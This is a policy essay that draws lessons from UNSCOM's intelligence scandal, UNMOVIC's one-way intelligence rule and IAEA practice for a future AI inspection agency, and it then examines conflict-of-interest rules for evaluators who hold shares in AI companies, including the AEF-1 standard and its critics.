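The Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first reports that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence on 6 January 1999. Annan's office responded that it had "no evidence of any kind", only rumours, and that Butler had denied the story when Annan asked him. The United Nations' statement, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), also denied that Annan wanted Butler to resign. A day later Annan's spokesman softened the response, saying that the allegations, if true, would damage UN disarmament work around the world.

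On the day of the first reports, American officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence through the inspectors, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). They also admitted that American spies had worked under cover in UNSCOM's teams for three years, but denied that the United States had directed UNSCOM's intelligence work, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies (1999). By 8 January they were openly describing details of the radio operation that they had persuaded The Washington Post to withhold the previous autumn.

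The official denials were narrow. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, denied that American officials and UNSCOM staff had ever gathered intelligence together in order to weaken Saddam's government. As Lippman and Goshko noted, this left open whether the United States had collected information to find weapons and then also used it for its own ends. Officials privately admitted to Lynch (1999), in *US Spying Goals in Iraq Called Difficult*, that Washington had used UN information to track Saddam's movements. Officials also told the Post that the information they kept had proved of little value against his government, but that does not show how they had hoped to use it.

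Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and the admissions proved it partly right. It also made claims that nobody substantiated, including that the UN had brought in germs to infect Iraqis. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Sergei Lavrov, said that Butler could not be trusted and must go, while France wanted inspections that did not depend on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL. Butler had no doubt that Russian officials had briefed Moscow on what they learned at UNSCOM, and he accused Russia of shedding "crocodile tears". Even if he was right, that was a reason for stricter rules on staff from every country.

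The accounts also served the interests of the people who gave them. American officials believed Annan's aides had leaked the story to get rid of Butler, whose confrontational inspections Annan disliked. Ritter said that he had to defend himself, and that he began to reveal intelligence matters only after the Pentagon disclosed that the FBI was investigating him for espionage. Butler said that Ritter claimed to have been present at conversations he had not attended, and Butler disputed whether some of them had taken place. The safest points to rely on are those that people with opposing interests conceded, such as the existence of the radio operation and Washington's control of it from 1998.

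Ritter's most serious suspicion, that an UNSCOM inspection was linked to a coup attempt, remains unproven. In June 1996 nine CIA paramilitary officers were on an UNSCOM team that tried to inspect sites of the Special Republican Guard. A CIA-backed coup attempt failed the same month, and some of its plotters came from units that the team wanted to inspect. Ritter thought the timing suspicious but said he had no direct evidence of a link. When an Iraqi told him that others were using UNSCOM to support a coup, Ritter angrily denied it. If the timing was a coincidence, UNSCOM had no good way to show this, because it had accepted covert operatives from a government that was trying to overthrow the one it was inspecting.

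### Did UNSCOM's information guide the bombing?

From 16 to 19 December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox. Their stated aim was to weaken Iraq's ability to make banned weapons or threaten its neighbours. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, the military analyst Arkin (1999) counted 49 of the 100 targets as part of the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and Saddam's guards. He counted only 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and most of the rest were air defences.

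Arkin wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. He had seen the target list and communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Ritter gave the example of a barracks in Tikrit where bombs hit the sleeping quarters of the commander and Saddam's bodyguards. He said only his inspection team could have supplied those details.

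Butler strongly doubted it. He said the United States had so many sources that the Pentagon was unlikely to rely on any one of them, and that Ritter could not know what it had used. American officials told Time that the radio operation had recorded details of possible targets but had helped "only moderately". Arkin himself told Lynch that using radio intercepts to plan a strike on a target in Baghdad was pure fantasy.

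Arkin's two statements are compatible because one concerned intercepted conversations and the other inspection files. A conversation may hint at where a man will spend the night, but an inspector's sketch of a barracks stays accurate for months. Some of UNSCOM's information plausibly reached the people who chose the targets. How much it contributed is still disputed, as is whether it came from eavesdropping or from ordinary inspections.

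Even if the United States had never intercepted a call, UNSCOM would still have known the layout of sensitive buildings and which machines Iraq could not replace, and inspectors on loan from governments would have carried that knowledge home. An AI agency's records of where a country keeps its chips, and how it powers and cools them, would be similarly useful to someone planning an attack.

### Did the scandal end the inspections?

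The dates show that newspaper reports of the spying did not lead Iraq to throw the inspectors out. Most of these dates come from UNSCOM's own report, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1999).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August 1998 | Iraq stops UNSCOM's disarmament inspections |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq stops all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring |
| 11 November 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws its staff |
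| 17 November 1998 | Staff return after Iraq promises full cooperation |
| 16 December 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws again, and the bombing begins |
| 6–8 January 1999 | Newspapers report the radio operation |
| 2 March 1999 | The Washington Post reports the camera operation |
| 27 March 1999 | A UN panel recommends changes to the inspections |
| December 1999 | The Security Council creates UNMOVIC to replace UNSCOM |

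UNSCOM had been out of Iraq for three weeks when the first reports appeared. Iraq had already said it would not let UNSCOM back without a new leader and structure, and that week it ruled out inspections of any kind.

The spying itself, as opposed to its exposure, may have helped to end the inspectors' access, but this is harder to establish. One night, Ritter led a convoy of 14 vehicles towards the offices of the Special Security Organization, and Iraqi soldiers stopped it at gunpoint. Iraq then expelled the American inspectors in the autumn of 1997 and accused them of espionage. Iraqi intelligence had also penetrated the 1996 coup plot, so Iraq may have genuinely suspected the inspectors of spying. But if Ritter is right about the decisions of April 1991, Iraq had chosen to hide its weapons programmes nearly five years before UNSCOM began to intercept its radio communications, so the spying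 cannot have caused the original concealment. It did give Iraq a better reason, or a better excuse, to refuse later inspections.

UNSCOM was also losing support in the Security Council before the scandal. By the autumn of 1997, Russia and France were pressing to replace active disarmament with long-term monitoring and to end sanctions. The bombing in December 1998, which the Council had not approved, deepened the split. Some members wanted Butler gone because of his general approach and his 15 December report that Iraq was not cooperating. He announced the following February that he would not seek another term.

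The disclosures mainly damaged UNSCOM's chances of returning to Iraq. Arms Control Today wrote in *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* that they might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. IPS, a news agency, reported in the spring that the United States and Britain could not push for a return to the old arrangements. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. UNSCOM's opponents could now argue that a different body should carry out any future inspections, without having to claim that Iraq was disarmed.

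Inspectors themselves accepted part of the criticism. Of the 20 members of the Council's disarmament panel, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. In March the panel recommended inspections that were "if anything, more intrusive" than before. But it also advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, and to monitor Iraq only for the purposes the Council had set. UNMOVIC later adopted reforms along these lines.

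People who had worked on the inspections blamed different parties for the end of UNSCOM. Ritter said that the United States had killed it. Kay said that Iraq had undermined it and that Ritter's revelations then finished it off. Butler blamed Iraq's deceit and a Council that would not enforce its own decisions. The dates better support Kay and Butler on how UNSCOM lost access, because Iraq blocked the inspections and the Council could not agree on a response. Ritter has the stronger case on why it could not return. Kay's complaint about the revelations is odd, since they could do so much harm only because much of what Ritter and the newspapers revealed was true.

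### Where the safeguards failed

UNSCOM did have some protections, but at each step it depended on the good faith of the government it was borrowing from.

| Step | What UNSCOM relied on | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing staff | A signed pledge of secrecy | Background checks, and control over the inspectors' pay and careers |
| Borrowing equipment | The lender's description of it | Someone independent to open it and test it |
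| Analysis elsewhere | The lender's view of what was relevant | Its own analysts, or a complete copy of the data |
| Use by the lender | Assurances | A record of what the lender kept and who received it |

A strict agreement on sharing would have improved the radio operation, since UNSCOM knew about it and could have insisted on complete transcripts. It would not have helped with the camera operation, because UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. An engineer from another country might have found them by taking a relay apart, or by checking whether it received signals that a camera link did not need. But UNSCOM apparently let the government that supplied the system also supply the technicians who maintained it, so the people best placed to find the antennas had reason to hide them.

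UNSCOM officials once became so suspicious about what the Americans were keeping that Washington arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and look at the raw material. The visit was a limited check, because the officials could examine only what the Americans showed them. Without its own log of what the devices had transmitted, UNSCOM could not tell whether the material was complete. An AI agency would be in the same position if it sent a company's records to a national laboratory for analysis and kept no copy.

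The reporting line failed as well. Ritter told Frontline that he once came across what he thought was American intelligence collection in Iraq under UNSCOM's cover. He believed Ekéus did not know about it. He would not say whether it was the camera operation, and he admitted he could have been mistaken. He took his concerns to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer said he could not talk about it and advised him to "stop digging", or he would have a problem with the FBI.

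Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum and took the matter no further. He later wondered whether that had been cowardly and whether he should have gone to Ekéus. "But I'm American, above all else," he said. Ritter's is the only account of this conversation, but it is more believable because it reflects badly on him. UNSCOM's chairman might have learned of the operation while it was still running if Ritter had been able to report it to someone who was not American, with protection from prosecution at home.

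## How can inspectors use national intelligence without serving it?

The people who redesigned the Iraq inspections in 1999 wanted inspectors to keep receiving intelligence from governments but stop supplying it to them. Defectors and spies would still tell governments things that inspectors could not find out alone. The new arrangement had only one real test in Iraq, about sixteen weeks of inspections that ended just before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

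### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

The Security Council's disarmament panel, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, gave fairly strict advice, even though UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, sat on it. The panel wanted the relationship with intelligence providers to be "one-way only", although inspectors could talk to a provider to clarify a tip (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

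The panel also wanted the inspectors to buy new monitoring technology independently and to have specifications for all the equipment they installed, including its power units. Full specifications would make it easier to spot additions such as the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's video relays.

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations. The Council asked that UNMOVIC's staff be international civil servants, bound by the UN Charter's ban on external instructions and recruited from as many countries as possible (United Nations' *UN Resolution 1284*). Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman.

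Blix's organizational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April, changed who employed the inspectors and who handled their information. The table also draws on *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC's later account of the two commissions.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Nearly all lent and paid by governments | UN employees on long-term contracts |
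| Extra inspectors for a mission | Lent by governments each time | People from a trained roster, on short UN contracts |
| Cost-free experts | The usual arrangement | Special cases only, with the chairman's approval |
| Incoming intelligence | Several groups received it, in Blix's impression | One office and the chairman |
| Monitoring equipment | Lenders sometimes installed and maintained it | UNMOVIC's technical division had this job |

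UNMOVIC also had its own unit to interpret aerial photographs, so it depended less on a government to explain what they showed.

About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. Those who remained on government contracts could apply for the new jobs but had no right to them. Some governments wanted Blix to take back no UNSCOM staff at all, but he refused because a completely new staff would have lost what UNSCOM knew about Iraq. His decision was sensible, since inspectors who had once been on loan from governments could now work only for the UN.

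A core staff of 40 was due to take a six-week UNMOVIC training course in the summer of 2000, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. The training covered weapons technology, safety, national sensitivities and how to handle hostile encounters, and the United States helped to run courses. Governments also had some influence over who took part. Before the third course, UNMOVIC (2000) asked member states to help it find suitable candidates. A government could therefore put forward one of its intelligence officers, but UNMOVIC decided whether to hire the officer and paid the officer's salary if it did.

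### Blix's one-way rule

In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, Blix explained how he would handle governments' intelligence at UNMOVIC. A government would give its intelligence to one official, an intelligence professional who would assess it critically. Only that official and Blix could see it unless the government allowed others to. If inspectors wanted to use it to choose a site or question a witness, the government would first judge whether this might expose its source. Blix had followed the same practice at the IAEA, and he would not accept any intelligence at UNMOVIC until he had hired the official.

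Governments that gave inspectors intelligence would get none in return. Blix said that UNMOVIC's job was to look for banned weapons, not for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns, and that he would dismiss anyone he found also working for another agency.

The rule was less absolute than its name suggests. Blix accepted that inspectors might have to tell governments what interested them. In a later interview, which Global Policy Forum reposted, he said he could also give intelligence services an idea of whether their sources were sound. Asking about the fermenters at one factory reveals what inspectors suspect there, and telling a service whether its informant was reliable reveals part of what they found. This is far less than UNSCOM gave away when it sent its raw recordings abroad, but an agency should still keep a record of every such conversation.

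UNMOVIC also passed information to governments openly. Blix reported every three months to the Security Council, where the governments most likely to supply intelligence had permanent seats. An advisory board, the College of Commissioners, met at least as often and included people from all five permanent members. Governments that set up an inspectorate are entitled to its findings, so the one-way rule can only stop any one of them from privately getting more than the others, or getting it sooner.

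The one-way rule worked less well for surveillance flights. In February and March 2003, American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft flew 16 missions for the inspectors. UNMOVIC could control its own copies of the photographs, but it could not use the rule to make an air force delete the originals.

### Inspections in 2002 and 2003

Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until 27 November 2002, after the Security Council had given it a "final opportunity" to disarm and the United States had threatened war. By the time they left on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. The IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

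The inspectors found 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical weapons. They also oversaw the destruction of about 70 banned missiles. But that June, Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of continuing or revived programmes for weapons of mass destruction (United Nations' *4768th meeting* (2003)). He added that this did not prove there were none.

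Tips from governments helped inspectors in Iraq very little. In the first two months, the inspectors visited 13 sites that American and British intelligence had named as major concerns and reported no sign of new weapons work, according to the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, from June 2003, Blix said that intelligence from around the world had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a stash of documents, and Blix initially wondered whether Iraq was hiding its archives in private homes, but a scientist might just have taken his papers home.

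Blix complained at first that he was getting too little intelligence. By January he had enough sites to visit, but they were the wrong ones. He pointed out that many of the tips came from defectors and that satellite photographs are easy to misread. American teams could search Iraq freely after the invasion, and by mid-June they had found no banned weapons either. This makes it less likely that governments had kept their best tips from Blix.

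After the American secretary of state presented intelligence on Iraq, Hans Blix told the Security Council that inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine themselves (*Report by Hans Blix*). If UNMOVIC had accepted that intelligence as evidence, it would have told the world that Iraq had weapons that nobody could later find.

### American pressure on Blix

Blix said that American officials at the UN and the State Department had supported his work and never complained to him. He learned of the criticism from newspapers, where unnamed people accused UNMOVIC of hiding what it knew about Iraqi drones and cluster bombs. He attributed the accusations to lower-level officials. More seriously, The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs* reports that the CIA investigated Blix at the request of Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary. Wolfowitz was reportedly furious when the investigation did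 not produce what he wanted.

Ten days before the invasion, Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said on television that the IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Blix, who had led the IAEA for most of that time, conceded that the agency had not found Iraq's undeclared sites before 1991, but said the CIA had not found them either. He thought Rice's reference to 1995 was to papers about a crash programme that had ended in 1991, and he had no idea what she meant by 1998.

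Iraq called Blix a spy. The Nation took his having enemies on both sides as a sign that he had probably got it about right, but this is weak evidence, because a biased or careless inspector can also annoy both sides.

Blix's reports are better evidence. He came closest to accusing Iraq over anthrax, where he had strong indications that it had not destroyed its whole stock. After reviewing the evidence with UNMOVIC's scientists, he decided it was not compelling and did not say that the anthrax existed. But he also refused to clear Iraq, because it still could not account for many items. Neither Washington nor Baghdad got the report it wanted, which suggests that neither controlled his conclusions.

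There is much less evidence about whether anyone leaked. UNMOVIC's inspections were unannounced, and UNMOVIC (2003) found no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of them beforehand. This is evidence against leaks to Baghdad, but not against leaks to Washington, which could have gone undetected. Newspapers exposed UNSCOM's camera operation only about three years after it began, while UNMOVIC was in Iraq for just sixteen weeks. The Iraqi government, which had the most reason to look for American spies in UNMOVIC, then fell.

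The staff rules were also not the only reason for the inspections' success. Iraq often refused access to UNSCOM and never to UNMOVIC, but by UNMOVIC's time it also faced the threat of an American invasion. In *Iraq* (2003), a report for the US Congress, Squassoni judged that this threat had probably increased the pressure to comply.

### How the IAEA handles tips

The IAEA faces the same problem whenever one member accuses another of hiding nuclear work. Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, interviewed Tariq Rauf, a former head of the agency's office for coordinating verification policy. Rauf described how a government might report that another country was trying to buy equipment on the black market. The reporting government often insists that the IAEA neither name it nor show its information to the accused country.

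Rauf said the IAEA cannot independently verify intelligence of this kind. After close scrutiny, a tip can justify questioning the accused country, but the agency needs other evidence before it takes further action. Its inspectors may already have some, because they study each country's whole nuclear programme and look for missing steps on the way to a bomb. For example, if a country has uranium but no declared enrichment plant, a report that it is buying parts for one would match a missing step they were already looking for.

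The accused country still has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence, so it cannot point out that a document is forged. Rauf thought reliance on intelligence had helped to politicise the agency's work. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and gives large additional sums, so a country that Washington accuses may well doubt that the inspectors are neutral.

In 2025 and 2026, Iran accused the IAEA of bias and of leaking its information, and the agency rejected the charges. According to Rauf, attacks on Iran followed IAEA reports within two weeks in June 2025 and within days in early 2026. Some observers concluded that the reports were the basis for the attacks, but Rauf called that conclusion "not at all accurate".

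The timing does not prove a leak, because the IAEA sends such reports to the governments on its Board, and an attacker could have read one without an inspector's help. To prove a leak, Iran would need evidence that someone at the agency had passed on information that the agency had not given to its members. The IAEA would find it just as hard to prove that nobody had, unless it could show who had opened each file.

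The charge of bias is harder to assess. Rauf said that at Board meetings Western governments often talk only about where Iran is not cooperating, while Russia and China play those failures down. Either side can therefore call a balanced report biased. He thought the IAEA's reputation for independence had recovered under its current head, Rafael Grossi, after people had seen his predecessor as close to the United States. Rauf, a former IAEA official, may be inclined to defend the agency, but his criticism of its use of intelligence makes him more credible.

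### A tip about an undeclared data centre

Suppose country A tells an AI agency that country B has put 20,000 undeclared AI chips in a closed aluminium smelter. A offers a satellite photograph and testimony from an informant it will not name.

**Receipt.** A gives the tip to the head of the agency's information office, a permanent employee from neither country. He signs for it and writes down A's conditions on who may read it and how the agency may use it. A should learn only that the tip has arrived, not whether the agency already suspected the smelter, so he has to react the same way in either case.

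**Logging.** He gives the tip a number and stores it apart from the agency's own findings, so nobody later mistakes A's claim for something an inspector saw. The log records everyone who opens the file. He also notes whether A has companies that compete with B's and how often A's earlier tips were right, and he tells A nothing at this step.

**Independent checking.** The agency's analysts look for evidence that did not come from A. The photograph cannot confirm the informant's story, because A supplied both. With servers and cooling, 20,000 chips might draw about 30 megawatts, which would be odd for a closed factory, so the analysts ask for electricity records. They also compare chip makers' sales with B's declarations and buy commercial satellite images, including some of a dozen other places so that the seller cannot guess which one matters.

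Agency staff may need to ask state A about intelligence it supplied. "When did you take this photograph?" reveals little, but "Did your informant go into the second building?" reveals that the agency is interested in the second building. The head of the information office therefore asks all the questions himself and logs them, and A learns only what it can infer from them.

**Inspection.** Suppose the sales records show that thousands of chips shipped to B are missing from its declarations, and the new images show cooling units on the smelter's roof. The agency can now justify a visit with its own evidence, which it can show to B without exposing A's informant. Nobody on the team is a national of A or on loan from it. The inspectors know which building to visit but not who reported it. They visit two other sites on the same trip, which makes it harder for B to work out that someone talked.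 The agency doesn't tell A about the visit in advance, though A may see it in satellite images.

**Reporting.** The inspectors find that B had 6,000 undeclared chips at the smelter. The agency reports this and B's explanation to all its members on the same day, so A learns no earlier than the others. No member gets the floor plan, the details of the power supply and cooling, or anything about the models on the machines, because that information could help someone bomb the building or copy B's work.

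Under Blix's practice, the agency could also tell A whether its informant was reliable. In this case A can work that out from the report. Private feedback would be most useful when a tip was wrong, but it would then tell A what was, or was not, inside a lawful building in B. A could exploit this by reporting every large building in B that it was curious about. The agency should therefore say nothing about individual tips that lead to no finding, and publish only their yearly total.

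### Will states share secrets for nothing?

Intelligence services usually expect something in return for their information. Israel saw American photographs when it helped UNSCOM, and Blix said that the services disliked his refusal to give them new information in exchange. Squassoni warned that the new rules on sharing intelligence and recruiting inspectors might hinder the inspections. She also noted that, after the first few years, tips or defectors had led or contributed to most of the breakthroughs of the 1990s.

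Blix thought this overstated what informants had contributed. He said the documents that came to light after Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 showed that Iraq had lied about its past, but did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon. He credited the biggest nuclear revelations to talks with an Iraqi scientist and to painstaking research by an IAEA team. He was defending his own agency's record. But if Squassoni is right, inspectors need tips, and it doesn't follow that they must give information in return.

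A government can have other reasons to share intelligence. Blix told the intelligence services that their greatest reward would be UNMOVIC finding the weapons. An agency can legally enter a building that a spy cannot, and other countries are more likely to believe its findings than a rival government's accusation. Governments also want to protect their sources, and the Amorim panel expected them to share more with an agency whose security they trusted. An agency that trades information with several services would find that trust harder to earn.

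UNMOVIC did receive more intelligence once inspections were about to begin, although it offered nothing in return. But the United States badly wanted inspectors to find weapons at the time. After the invasion, the United States had its own teams in Iraq and did not give UNMOVIC their progress report, so UNMOVIC (2003) could not properly assess the findings they claimed. Governments will share intelligence without getting anything in return when they want an inspection, but an agency cannot count on this at other times.

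An AI agency that refused to trade information would therefore probably receive fewer tips, most of them about the suppliers' rivals. Trading would bring in more tips, but it would give every inspected country a good reason to keep the inspectors out. It also would not persuade a government to report its own hidden data centre or an ally's. To find those sites, the agency would need information that does not depend on any one government's goodwill, such as chip makers' sales records and satellite images it buys itself.

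## Which financial interests should staff from AI companies have to give up?

An inspector who has left an AI company and ignores its requests can still own part of it. AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, so an agency that hires those researchers has to decide which shares they may keep. It also has to decide how to treat their spouses' shares, any jobs they are discussing and the donors who paid for their earlier work.

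### What 10,000 Anthropic shares are worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November. By 4 December the price had risen about 45 per cent, to roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

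Suppose a researcher left Anthropic with 10,000 shares and now tests models for an AI agency. In those fifteen days, her holding grew from $830,000 to about $1.2 million, a gain of about $373,500. That is nearly two years' pay for a senior professional at the UN in New York, who earns something like $200,000 a year, including the cost-of-living allowance.

Her own work could also affect the value of her shares. If she reported that a new Anthropic model was dangerous and the share price fell by 5 per cent, she would lose about $60,000, more than three months' pay. Nobody knows how far one report would move the price, but a finding that delayed an important release could plausibly cause a fall of that size.

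Agency staff can learn the agency's findings about a company before investors do. An agency therefore needs to ban all its staff from trading in AI companies' shares, including those who own none when they join. Otherwise an office assistant who saw a draft report on a company could bet on its share price falling the day before publication.

### Four remedies

The agency could ask the tester to declare her shares, keep her away from decisions that affect them, have her hand them to a trustee, or make her sell them.

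| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy | The whole interest | Low, though some people will not want to reveal their finances |
| Recusal | Her part in decisions that affect her shares | The interest, and her influence on colleagues | Low, but the agency loses much of her expertise |
| Blind trust | Her control and, in time, her knowledge of what she owns | An interest in whatever the trustee has not sold | Moderate, because of fees and loss of control |
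| Divestment | The interest in the shares | Friendships, habits of thought and hopes of going back | High, because of tax and lost growth |

Disclosure has the widest support. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal any potential conflicts when they produce and report results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts between evaluators and AI companies could require the same kind of disclosure that financial auditors have to make. If staff disclose their shares in AI companies, the agency can take them into account when assigning work, and readers can be more sceptical of the resulting report.

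Even after disclosing her shares, the tester loses $60,000 if her report is bad for the company. Readers cannot correct for this incentive, because they don't know which tests someone without shares would have run. Disclosure helps them even less when they cannot see the evidence, as with much of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relies on recusal. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in an evaluation of that company. Recusal works well when staff have scattered interests, but the leading AI companies are few and compete with each other. Suppose an agency tests the models of six companies equally often, and a tester owns shares in one of them. She misses a sixth of the work if she is recused only from that company, and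 all of it if she is also recused from its rivals, whose setbacks could raise the value of her shares.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what he buys or sells. A tester who puts 10,000 Anthropic shares into the trust has to assume it still holds them until the trustee tells her that he has sold them. If he sells them at once, she could have done that herself without paying him. A trust is more useful to someone with large and varied investments, provided the trustee may not buy shares in any company the agency oversees.

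Only a sale stops her report from changing the value of what she owns. It costs less than recruits may fear, since they keep the money. If she had sold at $83, she would have missed the $373,500 gain, but she would also have avoided the risk of a loss. The shares did fall below $83 within a week of listing, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*

Tax may put people off more. If she had paid almost nothing for her shares and the tax rate on the profit were 25 per cent, she would owe about $300,000 in tax on selling at $120, or a year and a half's pay. She would have owed tax whenever she sold, but the agency would be choosing the date. The US government lets its own officials defer this tax when ethics rules make them sell, if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Members of an AI agency could promise its staff the same treatment.

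The agency should require anyone who chooses tests, inspects sites, handles tips or approves reports to sell any shares on a banned list. Disclosure and the trading ban would normally be enough for its translators and accountants. The list should include every AI company the agency oversees, and the chip makers and cloud companies that depend heavily on them. It can leave out broad investment funds. If a tester has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 3 per cent of its money in Anthropic, a 5 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price costs her $150.

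### Interests that are hard to sell

Unvested shares are shares that a company has promised an employee but will hand over only if she stays. If she resigns, she normally loses them, which ends the conflict of interest at her expense. At $120 a share, an employee with 5,000 unvested shares would lose $600,000, or three years' pay at the agency.

Her company may offer to hand over her shares early because she is entering public service. This would remove her reason to please the company later, but it is also a large gift from a company she is about to inspect, and the UN standards tell staff to refuse such payments. An agency could reasonably make an exception if the company offers the same terms to everyone who leaves for public service and hands over the shares before her first day, so that she can sell them. It should never accept a promise to restore her shares if she returns, because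 she would then depend on the company's goodwill while she worked at the agency.

The agency could compensate her itself, but doing so for ten recruits with 5,000 unvested shares each would cost $6 million, more than half the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

Shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell, because the owner may need the company's permission and may find no other buyer. If the agency gives a recruit three months to sell, the company can decide whether she meets the deadline and what price she gets. The agency should settle the terms of the sale before it hires her. For example, the company could buy the shares at a price set by an outside valuer, or she could sell them the next time it lets employees sell. Until she has sold them, she should do only work that does not affect the company or its rivals. A non-binding pledge to give the shares to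 charity isn't enough, because she can change her mind, and even if she doesn't, she may want the gift to be large.

A tester whose husband owns 10,000 Anthropic shares has much the same financial interest as if she owned them herself. The agency cannot order him to sell, since he doesn't work for it, but it can refuse to let her test AI models until he does. If he still works at Anthropic, his salary and new shares would continue the conflict even after he sold, so she should not test the company's models or its rivals'. The agency will lose some good people because of this rule, since the field is small and researchers in it often marry each other.

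A founder's husband or wife shouldn't inspect the founder's company, even when the family has a good reason for refusing to sell its shares. For example, the shares may carry votes, and the founder may believe, perhaps rightly, that selling them would hand control to people who care less about safety.

For other relatives, the agency needs a rule it can enforce. If the rule covered every cousin, staff would often not know whether they were complying. But a rule that covered only spouses and children would let a tester give her shares to her brother the week before she joined. The agency could treat shares as still hers if she gave them to a relative or friend in the two years before joining.

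Selling assets does not remove the conflict of interest created by a possible job. A tester who discusses a job with an AI company should therefore tell the agency when the talks begin and immediately stop work on that company and its rivals. If the rule applied only after a firm offer, she could spend weeks trying to impress a future employer with her report. Stopping work immediately would sometimes take a tester off an assessment halfway through, so a second person should always know enough to finish it.

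### AEF-1 and its critics

Organisations that already evaluate AI companies have tried to write rules for these cases. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve such organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 bars the company being evaluated from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist lists specific questions based on these principles.

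The Forum's best-documented critic is Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist. On 28 November, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members were too close to the AI industry through their donors and staff. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. Five days later, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard was full of loopholes.

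He first criticized the checklist's question on employment, which asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who will start there next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually count past interests too. PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

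Bak-Coleman gave three examples:

- METR's assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job.

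The criticism is correct about the question but less convincing about the standard as a whole, because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts is wide enough to cover a job offer or a recent job. He cites METR's own transparency disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have told its readers about the talks even though the checklist did not cover them. The bigger weakness is that this part of AEF-1 requires only disclosure, when someone discussing a job with a company should not be assessing that company at all.

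He offered no evidence that the talks affected METR's findings, and it is hard to say which way any bias would have gone. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up was worrying for safety, but investors may have been pleased to read it two weeks before the shares began trading. An agency therefore can't assume that a biased tester will be lenient, because an alarming report can also raise a share price.

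His second objection was that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by its competitors. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but lets Goodfire continue as an evaluator. He acknowledged that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

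American cardiologists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with one under discussion may join the debate but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI agency would have to adapt this rule, because the people who design and run a test influence its result before anyone votes. A tester with ties to a rival of the company being tested could answer colleagues' questions but should not choose the tests or write the findings.

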